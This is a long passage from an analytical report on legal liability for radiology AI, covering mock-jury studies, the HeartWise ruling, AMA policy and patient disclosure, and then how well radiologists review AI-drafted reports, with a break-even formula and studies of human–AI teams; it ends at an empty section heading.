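The researchers' earlier conference abstract on this experiment, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reported a stronger result. Jurors were more likely to find against a physician who used the score and ignored its recommendation to operate. The published conclusion is more cautious, so any effect on the verdict was probably fragile. The weaker effect may not be due to the more realistic trial, since a simple scoring system may impress jurors less than AI does.

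Participants in the 2026 radiology experiment received a brief explanation of the duty of care, but much less guidance than a judge would give a jury. They also decided only whether the radiologist had breached that duty, not whether the breach caused the harm.

Asking only about the radiologist may also have distorted the answers, because participants could not blame the hospital or the developer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in four non-medical accidents involving generative AI. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Participants in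 the radiology experiments may likewise have blamed the radiologist for what they would otherwise have blamed on the software. But people may blame physicians more than others even when they can blame both. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so jurors' attitudes may affect radiologists mainly through settlements. A lawyer who expects a jury to punish a radiologist for rejecting the AI's flag will advise her to pay more, even if that expectation comes from mock jurors who spent a few minutes reading about a hypothetical patient.

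All of the radiology cases also begin with a missed diagnosis, so they leave out the lawsuits that AI prevents by preventing misses and can't show whether using it increases a radiologist's overall legal risk. Suppose every patient with a missed bleed sued, and real juries found against radiologists at the same rates as the participants did. A radiologist would lose fewer lawsuits with AI than without it if it prevented more than 23% of her misses, even if it had flagged every bleed she still missed. That threshold would be higher if a saved flag made patients more likely to sue, which is plausible because it gives their lawyers evidence to show a jury.

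## The HeartWise ruling and the dispute over who should pay

Mock jurors can show how people might judge a radiologist, but courts decide whether a hospital or developer can be held liable to the patient. American courts have set few precedents on medical AI. A 2023 Alabama Supreme Court ruling that has drawn attention concerns a heart-screening program called HeartWise, not radiology software. The opinion gives software companies whose contracts leave medical decisions to doctors much less protection than it may seem to.

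### Why the record is thin

US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute divides responsibility between them and the software, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Lawyers therefore have to argue from the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. Two decades of computer-aided detection gave them little help. In 2005 the expert witness Matthew Freedman said that no lawsuit over a missed breast cancer had depended on the software's marks, though AuntMinnie doubted this.

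Few malpractice claims reach a verdict, so the lack of rulings doesn't show that disputes are rare. Many claims end without payment because the patient drops them or a judge dismisses them. Most paid claims are settled, which leaves no judicial opinion, and the parties often agree to keep the terms confidential. A hospital whose radiologist dismissed a correct flag has reason to settle early, so the cases with the clearest evidence about AI may be among the least likely to reach a judge. Precedents come mainly from appeals, because jurors give no reasons for their verdicts and those verdicts don't bind other courts.

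Some patients may never learn that software was involved. *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a Georgia lawsuit by Tammy Carnley, whose husband found her unresponsive in October 2024. Her complaint alleges that a misread CT scan delayed her treatment, and that the emergency doctor did not promptly order a scan of her blood vessels or transfer her to a stroke centre. She is suing the hospital, the doctor and two teleradiology companies, among others.

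Hospitals often run triage software on stroke scans, so a lawyer with a case like this would want to know whether a program had analysed the scan, what it found and who received the alert. The signed report may not include any of this, and if the lawyer doesn't ask, the court file will describe a purely human error, whatever the software did.

### A normal report for Joshua Sampson

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died eight months earlier of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health, which licensed the clinic's screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

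According to the opinion in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, clinic staff in the program performed up to 31 tests, including an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software. The software compared each result with a set of protocols and labelled it normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

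Sampson's ultrasound measurements came back normal. Saylor had read the ECG himself and thought it was normal too. In September a nurse practitioner advised Sampson to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, and his mother testified that the nurse also gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

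Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. The sonographer took measurements from them, the software labelled the measurements, and Saylor reviewed the labels. The procedure did not require a doctor to look at the images.

### What the court decided

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued for wrongful death. She accused all the defendants of negligence, and accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud over the program's advertising. In September 2022 the trial judge granted *summary judgment* to every defendant, so no jury would hear the case. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision in May 2023.

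| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Stayed dismissed | The alleged mistakes were the doctors' responsibility, and no evidence showed that HeartWise had done its own work badly |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
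| Fraud by the clinic | Stayed dismissed | Sampson saw the clinic's sign and brochure only after arriving for his appointment |

Reviving a claim lets it continue but doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. The fraud claim against HeartWise survived on rather thin evidence. Sampson's mother thought the family had looked at the website together, but she also said he would have gone to the clinic because his sister, a nurse, recommended it. Justice Cook dissented on this claim, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" on a form asking how he had heard of the clinic and had not ticked "internet". The court didn't consider whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge.

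Against the negligence claim, HeartWise cited its licence agreement, under which the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". It compared its program to an X-ray or a blood pressure monitor, whose results a doctor has to interpret. Alicia Sampson cited an earlier Alabama case about a child electrocuted by a hotel vending machine. The machine's distributor had its contract with the hotel, but the court held that a company that carries out a contract carelessly can be liable to people outside the contract whom it could foreseeably injure.

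The court agreed that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it said HeartWise would be responsible for entering data incorrectly or using inaccurate protocols. The complaint alleged neither. It accused HeartWise of misinterpreting the ECG and the ultrasound, missing the diagnosis and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist, but the agreement left interpretation, diagnosis and referral to the doctors.

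Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist and one of the widow's experts, testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. "I'm not criticizing HeartWise," he said. On appeal, the widow argued that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not supported it. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under Alabama's medical liability statute, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

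HeartWise's licensing agreement left final decisions to doctors. This was one of several reasons the negligence claim failed, but it did not protect HeartWise from the fraud claim. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, therefore oversimplifies in writing that the developer was not liable because of the agreement.

### How far the ruling reaches imaging software

HeartWise apparently never received Sampson's ultrasound images, so it could not have misread them. An imaging program, by contrast, analyses the scan. If it gives a visible tumour a score of 5 out of 100, the patient can blame the algorithm, which corresponds to the protocols that the court treated as HeartWise's responsibility.

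A radiology developer would argue that the FDA's categories leave the diagnosis to a clinician, much as HeartWise pointed to its licence. By the Alabama court's reasoning, this should be a good defence against a claim that the developer failed to diagnose the patient, but it is a weak one against a claim that the developer sold an inaccurate algorithm, if the patient makes that claim and has an expert to support it.

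The fraud ruling matters most for clinics and developers that advertise AI directly to patients, since few people otherwise choose a hospital because of the software that will sort their CT scans. A woman who picked a breast clinic because its website promised that AI would catch what doctors miss might have a claim like the Sampsons'.

Courts in other states don't have to follow the Alabama ruling, and they have good reason to be cautious with it because it depended so heavily on what one complaint left out. The ruling is even less helpful for software that issues reports on its own, because a contract can't leave the decision to a doctor who never sees the image.

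### Suing the radiologist, the hospital or the developer

The most straightforward claim is against the radiologist. It is for ordinary negligence, and another radiologist can testify about what a competent colleague would have seen.

Under *vicarious liability*, a hospital can be liable for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many American radiologists belong to independent practices, which gives the hospital a defence, but many states still hold it liable if the patient reasonably believed that the radiologist worked for the hospital. The hospital can also be negligent itself if it chose the software carelessly or failed to monitor it. A patient's lawyer would ask whether the hospital tested the software on its own patients, whether it tested again after buying new scanners, and what it did with the results.

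Calling the software a defective product may not make a claim against a hospital easier. In a case that does not appear to involve AI, the Alabama Supreme Court (2024) let a patient use product-liability and warranty theories against a health system but held that the state's rules on the medical standard of care still applied.

Product liability is the more natural claim against a developer. The patient might argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and even where it does, a design claim is expensive to prove. A radiologist can testify about a missed tumour after looking at one mammogram, but to show that an algorithm is defective, the patient needs its test results and error rates, and in many states must also identify a better design that the developer could have used. That helps explain why Brian Sheppard,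 a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies "do not typically have much exposure" in these cases.

A developer accused of giving inadequate warnings can invoke the *learned intermediary* doctrine, under which the maker of a drug or medical device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor weighs the risks on the patient's behalf. The defence depends on the warning reaching someone who can use it. If a developer knows that its program misses more bleeds on one brand of scanner but mentions this only in a technical file that no radiologist sees, radiologists can't allow for the weakness. The doctrine is also no defence to a claim that the design was defective.

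FDA clearance gives developers less protection from lawsuits than they might expect. Federal law stops states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this law blocks most state-law claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker because the 510(k) clearance process had compared the device with an older one without establishing that it was safe.

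The ImageChecker, which the FDA approved in 1998 under the stricter process, therefore had stronger legal protection than most of the programs that replaced it. The law is less settled for products that opened a new category through the De Novo route, such as ContaCT. The FDA writes special controls for these categories, and a developer could argue that state law cannot add to them.

A contract can change who pays the damages a court awards. In an *indemnity clause*, one party promises to cover what another has to pay. If a jury orders the developer to pay $1 million and the hospital has indemnified it, the hospital bears the cost. The patient can still sue the developer, because the patient never signed the contract. But a developer whose customers pay for its errors has less reason to prevent them, and a small radiology practice's malpractice insurance may not cover what the practice has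 promised to pay.

### One missed cancer, two lawsuits

Suppose one radiologist reads a 52-year-old American woman's mammogram and reports it as normal, although it shows a small tumour that most competent radiologists would have noticed. A year later the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes, and she sues. In one version of the case, the software marked nothing and the radiologist agreed with that result. In the other, it outlined the tumour, but the radiologist dismissed the outline as scar tissue.

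| Defendant | Deference: the software marked nothing | Override: the software outlined the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Strong claim, because the whole image was there to read | Stronger claim, because there was also a warning |
| Hospital | Liable if it employs the radiologist, and perhaps for failing to test or monitor the software | Liable if it employs the radiologist, and perhaps for letting one person reject a strong warning |
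| Developer | Possible claim, if the patient can prove a defect in the algorithm or its warnings | Almost no claim, because the software found the tumour |

In the deference version, a single miss does not prove that the algorithm was defective, since every screening test misses some cancers. The patient would have to show an actual defect, such as a threshold that let through far too many tumours like hers. The developer would also argue that the radiologist would have missed her tumour anyway.

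She can partly answer this with the British eye-tracking experiment. Its results imply that in 100 readings of cancers the software had missed, readers would miss 29 without the software and 61 with it. If readers who miss a tumour unaided also miss it with the software, then 32 of the 61 misses, or 52%, would not have happened without the software. A patient in a civil case normally has to show that the cause she alleges is more likely than not, so 52% would be just enough. The experiment was small and the researchers had selected the cancers, so the figure is far too uncertain to decide a case, but it does show that "the radiologist had the whole image" is not a complete answer.

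The radiologist could use the same experiment to shift part of the blame. Suppose the jury sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the radiologist, 15% to the hospital and 25% to the developer. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so if the patient had not sued the developer, she could lose the developer's $250,000. She therefore has a reason to sue all three, even though the case against the developer is the hardest and most expensive to prove.

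In the override version, the developer can show that its product worked, and mock-jury experiments suggest that jurors would be less forgiving of the radiologist. The radiologist's best defence is a reason recorded at the time, such as a note of earlier surgery at that spot. If the hospital knew that its radiologists were rejecting nearly every flag because so many were false, and did nothing, it deserves some of the blame too.

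So the radiologist risks liability in both versions, while the developer is at serious risk in only one. In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers similarly argued that doctors face an almost superhuman expectation, because they have to rely on AI to reduce errors and also know when to reject it. This doesn't excuse a radiologist who dismisses an outlined tumour without a good reason, but she can't know which version she is in when she opens the mammogram.

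State medical boards can discipline a doctor even if nobody sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, issued guidance in 2024 under which physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. In the deference version, "the software found nothing" would be a weak explanation.

### What the AMA wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants others to bear much of this liability. In November 2023, its board approved AI principles that cover liability. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user "seems misguided", because the developer or the organisation that bought the software will often be at fault.

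In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides duties among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In it, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when others control how it is built and deployed, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

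The policy that followed in November calls for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA had already said that whoever mandates AI should bear the liability and that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*.

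The case for protecting physicians is strongest where they can't check what the software did. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. In radiology, the clearest example is the man whose brain bleed the triage software failed to flag, because the radiologist who followed the worklist was using the software as intended.

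The meaning of "as intended" is much less clear for the missed mammogram. Labels for detection software tell the radiologist to review the whole image independently. If a radiologist does that and carelessly misses a visible tumour, a broad law might protect her simply because the software was running, although she would have been liable without it. A narrow law might treat the miss as proof that she had not reviewed the image properly, which would leave hardly anyone protected. The published summaries of the policy don't specify which approach to take, so legislators would have to choose.

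The AMA also wants physicians to direct the use of AI in patient care, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. That makes a broad liability shield harder to defend. Physicians can reasonably want authority over a tool without paying for its hidden defects, but if they insist on making the final decision, they can't easily disclaim responsibility when it turns out badly.

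People would also disagree about what counts as "required use." A hospital that orders radiologists to accept the software's findings has plainly required it. Another hospital may never issue such an order, but its radiologists have little choice if it installs the software on every workstation, shows the software's marks by default and sets a reading quota that assumes everyone uses it. A sensible law would consider working conditions as well as written policy.

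Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the software performs, Bettelheim writes, because its inner workings can make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. These positions, though not direct replies to the AMA, show how hard it would be to reach a deal. A hospital can't inspect a vendor's algorithm, but it has the patients' later diagnoses, which the vendor needs to find out what the algorithm missed.

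A lawyer for the injured woman would object that she may get nothing if a new law protects the radiologist and the developer defeats her claim as HeartWise did. The radiologist is the easiest defendant for her to sue and usually has insurance. The insurance requirement would help only if she could win against the developer. A fair version of the AMA's plan would therefore make the woman's claim against the developer easier to prove while protecting the physician, for instance by giving her access to the product's error rates and update history.

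Experts disagree about where the courts are heading. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Sheppard expects software companies to become better at protecting themselves. Sheppard, who studies malpractice litigation, is probably the better guide to what will happen to radiologists in the next few years, because Hilbert was describing AI in general. AJMC, citing the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, compares medical AI to aviation, where pilots, systems and manufacturers share the fault when automation fails.

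### Telling the patient

These claims are of little use to a patient who doesn't know that AI helped read her scan. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that doctors should have to tell her. Rodriguez bases this argument on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 federal appeals decision that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important when deciding whether to agree to treatment. Courts already consider it relevant that a different surgeon will operate, a trainee will take part or an outside company will read a scan. Rodriguez thinks the same should apply when software materially shapes the diagnosis.

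The proposed rule would require an acknowledgement once AI is no longer just a background tool and meaningfully influences the judgement. The doctor would not have to explain how the algorithm works, and the patient would have no right to veto the algorithm or demand a purely human reading. The AMA's earlier principles also called for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *AMA unveils ethical framework for healthcare AI*.

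The line between a background tool and a participant would be hard to draw. Software that outlines a tumour clearly participates, but software can also influence a reading when it marks nothing and appears to be in the background. In the experiments, missing marks led readers to miss cancers. The rule would work better if it covered any program that could have influenced the reading, whether or not it flagged anything.

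Disclosure would also help a patient in court less than it might seem. To win a claim over missing information, she normally has to show that having it would have changed what happened. Most women would probably have had the mammogram anyway, just as Sampson might have gone to the clinic on his sister's advice alone. Many states also use a standard more favorable to doctors, based on what physicians customarily disclose.

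A better reason for disclosure is that it would preserve evidence. The radiology report could record the program's name and version, what it marked, and whether the radiologist saw the result before reaching a conclusion. Radiologists may resist this, since a recorded flag can be used against them. But the same record would show when the software had also missed the tumour, and a patient who read it would know there was a developer to ask about.

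## What radiology suggests about overseeing more capable AI

Most of the software described so far gives the radiologist one thing to check, such as an outline on a mammogram or an alert about a brain bleed. Newer programs draft the entire report. The radiologist has to compare every sentence with the scan, then search the scan for anything the draft leaves out. People will probably oversee more capable AI similarly, by reviewing complete contracts or computer programs that the AI has written. Drafted reports are therefore the part of radiology most relevant to AI in general, though the comparison has serious limits.

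### Faster reports

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied the everyday use of AI-drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine, an American group of 12 hospitals that developed its own software. Radiologists could open a draft within seconds of an X-ray and edit it. In the 11,980 cases where they did, a report took an average of 160 seconds, compared with 189 for a matched set of X-rays the same radiologists had read earlier. Colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found the two groups equally accurate. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the others.

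This is reassuring, but it can't rule out a small rise in serious mistakes. The reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports, and a correction appears only if somebody notices the error. Radiologists also chose when to use a draft, though they edited the drafts rather than just signing them. Their changes amounted to 31% of the draft's words for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays.

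The same hospitals later used drafts for CT scans. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) reports that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report in a study of 52,230 scans, with no difference in how often radiologists corrected reports afterwards. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a Korean experiment in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays about 14 seconds faster each with drafts and caught more of certain findings. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that the experiment's corresponding author worked for the developer.

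Good drafts do not always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small study outside radiology, three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in 24 AI-written reports but did not feel that they had saved any effort. They were still responsible for the content, so they had to check all of it. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". When AI drafts do save a lot of time, some of the saving may come from less checking.

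### How many errors radiologists catch

At Northwestern, 33 X-rays over 11 weeks showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to contact the treating team. The software's draft reports failed to flag nine of them. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, and such findings are the easiest to miss when a draft lists nothing significant. But the count includes only cases that a radiologist reported, so it can't show how many cases both the radiologist and the software missed.

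Planting errors avoids that problem. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write draft reports for 20 chest CTs, based on the original reports, and put one to three errors into half of the drafts. One qualified radiologist and two residents edited either these drafts or a standard template for a normal scan. The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. Final reports contained an average of 0.27 serious errors with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the share of planted errors that the readers caught, and four of its seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company. The drafts were also unusually good apart from the planted errors, because the rest came from real reports.

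In other experiments, readers had the sole task of finding errors:

- Four radiologists in *RadMatch* (2026) logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In the worst reports they must have missed at least one planted error in six.
- Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and less senior ones 80%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. GPT-4 caught 83%.
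- In a similar test on head CT reports, human readers caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors.

These figures probably overstate what radiologists would catch on a busy shift. The readers knew there were errors to find, and some errors, such as mixing up left and right, can be spotted from the text alone.

Reviewers also disagree about the errors that real software makes. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) had three radiologists review each report. Of the errors and omissions they noted in AI-written reports, 80% were noted by only one of the three, so the average reviewer noted between 40% and 47% of all those noted by anyone. The radiologists agreed even less about reports written by people, so part of the disagreement must be about what counts as an error.

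A second person may catch some of what the first misses. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts and a senior radiologist finalised the reports. The juniors' reports scored 4.36 for quality with the drafts and 4.12 without. But the final review takes a senior radiologist's time, which hospitals hope the drafts will save.

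In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The studies measured errors too differently for the reviewers to combine the results into an overall error rate.

Two companies have nevertheless moved closer to selling this kind of software in the United States. Aidoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had given a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced one for its drafting software in November. A designation gives a company more contact with FDA staff and priority when it applies, but it is not a clearance, and neither company can yet sell its product for routine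 use. Only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

Both companies have published encouraging figures. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study by Aidoc of more than 20,000 cases. Reviewers who did not know which reports had used the software found important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. Harrison.ai says that its drafts halved reporting time in a pilot study and contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. A hospital would also want to know how many abnormalities radiologists miss because the draft leaves them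 out.

### When review helps

Whether a reviewer improves an AI's work depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils by changing something that was right. If every mistake is equally costly, review helps only if:

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 drafts.

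| | AI wrong in 2% of drafts | AI wrong in 1% of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 120 | 60 |
| Correct drafts she spoils | 98 | 99 |
| Wrong after review | 178 | 139 |

A reviewer who performs equally well in both cases removes 22 errors in one and adds 39 in the other. The break-even point is *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), or about 1.6%. As the AI gets better, a reviewer has to intervene more selectively to avoid adding more errors than she removes.

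Mistakes in medicine are rarely equally harmful, though. If leaving an AI error in place is *k* times as bad as spoiling a correct output, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by *k*. At an error rate of 1%, review helps if *k* is above 1.65. A missed brain bleed is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, so a hospital could sensibly keep a reviewer who adds to the total number of errors. A reviewer's changes to text that was already correct may also be trivial. The radiologists in *RadMatch* logged three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, and rated none of the three clinically significant.

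Human review can also do harm when one kind of error is much worse than another. In the British screening experiment, readers overruled about 25 of the AI's false recalls for every correct recall they overruled. If every overruled correct recall delayed a diagnosis, and a delayed diagnosis is worse than about 25 needless recalls, the readers did more harm than good by overruling the AI. But the AI had often outlined the wrong spot, so the readers did better than this comparison suggests.

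The formula treats *d* as fixed, but it may well fall as the AI improves. A reviewer who sees one wrong draft in 50 has more reason to stay alert than one who sees one in 1,000. The readers in the Swedish mammography experiment probably became quicker to suspect cancer because it was so common in the cases they read. Tests that plant errors in half the drafts may inflate *d* in the same way.

There are some signs that people check less when they use AI. The review of *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation* cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened readings from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, but not when it found something. The shorter readings are efficient if the AI's normal results are right, but they are also where a missed finding would be. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants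 corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and rewriting a paragraph of a draft takes more work than dismissing an outline. Fluent writing might also make errors harder to notice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

A lower *d* does not necessarily change the break-even point. If the reviewer simply intervenes half as often, *d* and *f* both halve, so she corrects half as many errors and introduces half as many. The danger is that she gets worse at telling wrong drafts from right ones. In the 2% example, if *d* fell to 45% and *f* stayed at 1%, she would correct 90 errors and introduce 98.

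### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

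The benefit of combining people and AI also depended on which was better alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. People who know more than the AI can often tell when to trust it, while those who know less tend to override it at the wrong moments, as most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have done.

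The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and some later results look much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and made the outcome worse in 0.6%. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* tested radiologists on written findings from 500 brain MRI scans. AI support changed about a quarter of their diagnoses, and 81% of the changes were right, which raised their accuracy from about 77% to 93%. But these studies compare AI-assisted readings with people working alone. A doctor who copied an excellent program every time would also get impressive results, and Vaccaro and colleagues would ask whether the AI alone would have done better.

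Simulations of breast screening in Victoria, Australia, made both comparisons using 149,105 past examinations with known outcomes. The programme uses two radiologists, and a third if they disagree. The table assumes that seeing the AI's output does not influence anyone.

| Who reads the mammograms | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Human readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, and a third if they disagree | 79.8% | 96.0% | None |
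| The AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | All |
| The AI replaces one of the first two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | 48% |
| The AI decides the clearest cases and radiologists the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | 81% |
| The AI sends most cases to one radiologist and the rest to the usual readers | 77.2% | 95.7% | 46% |

The researchers then simulated automation bias by making radiologists switch to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right. This helped a radiologist working alone, because the average radiologist found 66.3% of the cancers and the AI found 75%. When the AI replaced one reader, the whole system found more than 75%, so copying the AI lowered that share. Even so, the third reader could switch in up to about 30% of disagreements before the programme found fewer cancers than it does now.

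So deference can help or harm, depending on what it replaces. The term "automation bias" can obscure this because it sounds like a defect in the person. The simulations leave a lot out, however. Real radiologists don't switch at random, and they would probably behave differently if the AI had removed the easy cases. The last row resembles MASAI, the Swedish trial, yet sensitivity rose in MASAI. MASAI involved different software and different women, but one likely reason for the rise is that its radiologists could see the AI's marks and used them well.

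### Elish on who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, gave a name to a worry that runs through this whole subject. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system. The argument has three steps:

1. In an automated system, control over what happens is spread across designers, managers, operators and machines.
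2. Courts and the public still look for an individual who was in charge, and usually settle on the person nearest the accident.
3. That person therefore takes the blame for failures over which she had little control.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. After years of reliable automation, they had little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings. Much of the attention nevertheless went to their mistakes.

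Elish's first step fits the radiologist who followed the worklist while a man with an unflagged brain bleed waited. It fits much less well when a radiologist misses a visible tumour on a mammogram, because the fact that software was running does not by itself make her a crumple zone.

The mock-jury experiments give the second step some support, although participants could blame only the radiologist. It is also much easier to sue a radiologist than a developer, which gives the step some further support.

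A critic of this conclusion could also reply that radiologists accept this role, that they are well paid for it, and that the American Medical Association wants physicians to direct how AI is used in patient care. That is a reasonable answer if radiologists have the time and information to do the job. It fails if a hospital buys drafting software, doubles the number of reports each radiologist must sign, and then points to her signature when a draft turns out to be wrong, because she would have had less control over the result.

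### Green on policies that rely on oversight

Elish writes about blame after an accident, while Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) considers how the promise of oversight affects which algorithms are adopted in the first place. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for example to assess defendants or benefit claimants. The policies rely on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. According to Green, the evidence shows that people can't do this reliably, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Requiring oversight therefore gives false reassurance, makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt, and shifts responsibility to the staff who use them.

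Radiology supports part of this. Harrison.ai argued for skipping FDA review partly on the grounds that a radiologist would be present, which is very close to what Green warns about.

But in the test of software for lung clots described earlier, radiologists and the AI together made far fewer errors than the AI alone. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong if it means that human reviewers add nothing. A reviewer can miss some errors and still be worth having if she satisfies the inequality above, as some reviewers plainly do.

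Green's proposed remedy survives this objection. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it. A hospital following this rule would measure *d* and *f* for its own radiologists before relying on them as a safeguard. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI would treat software as less risky if a professional supervises it, but Green would presumably want the agency to see those measurements first.

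### Where the comparison breaks down

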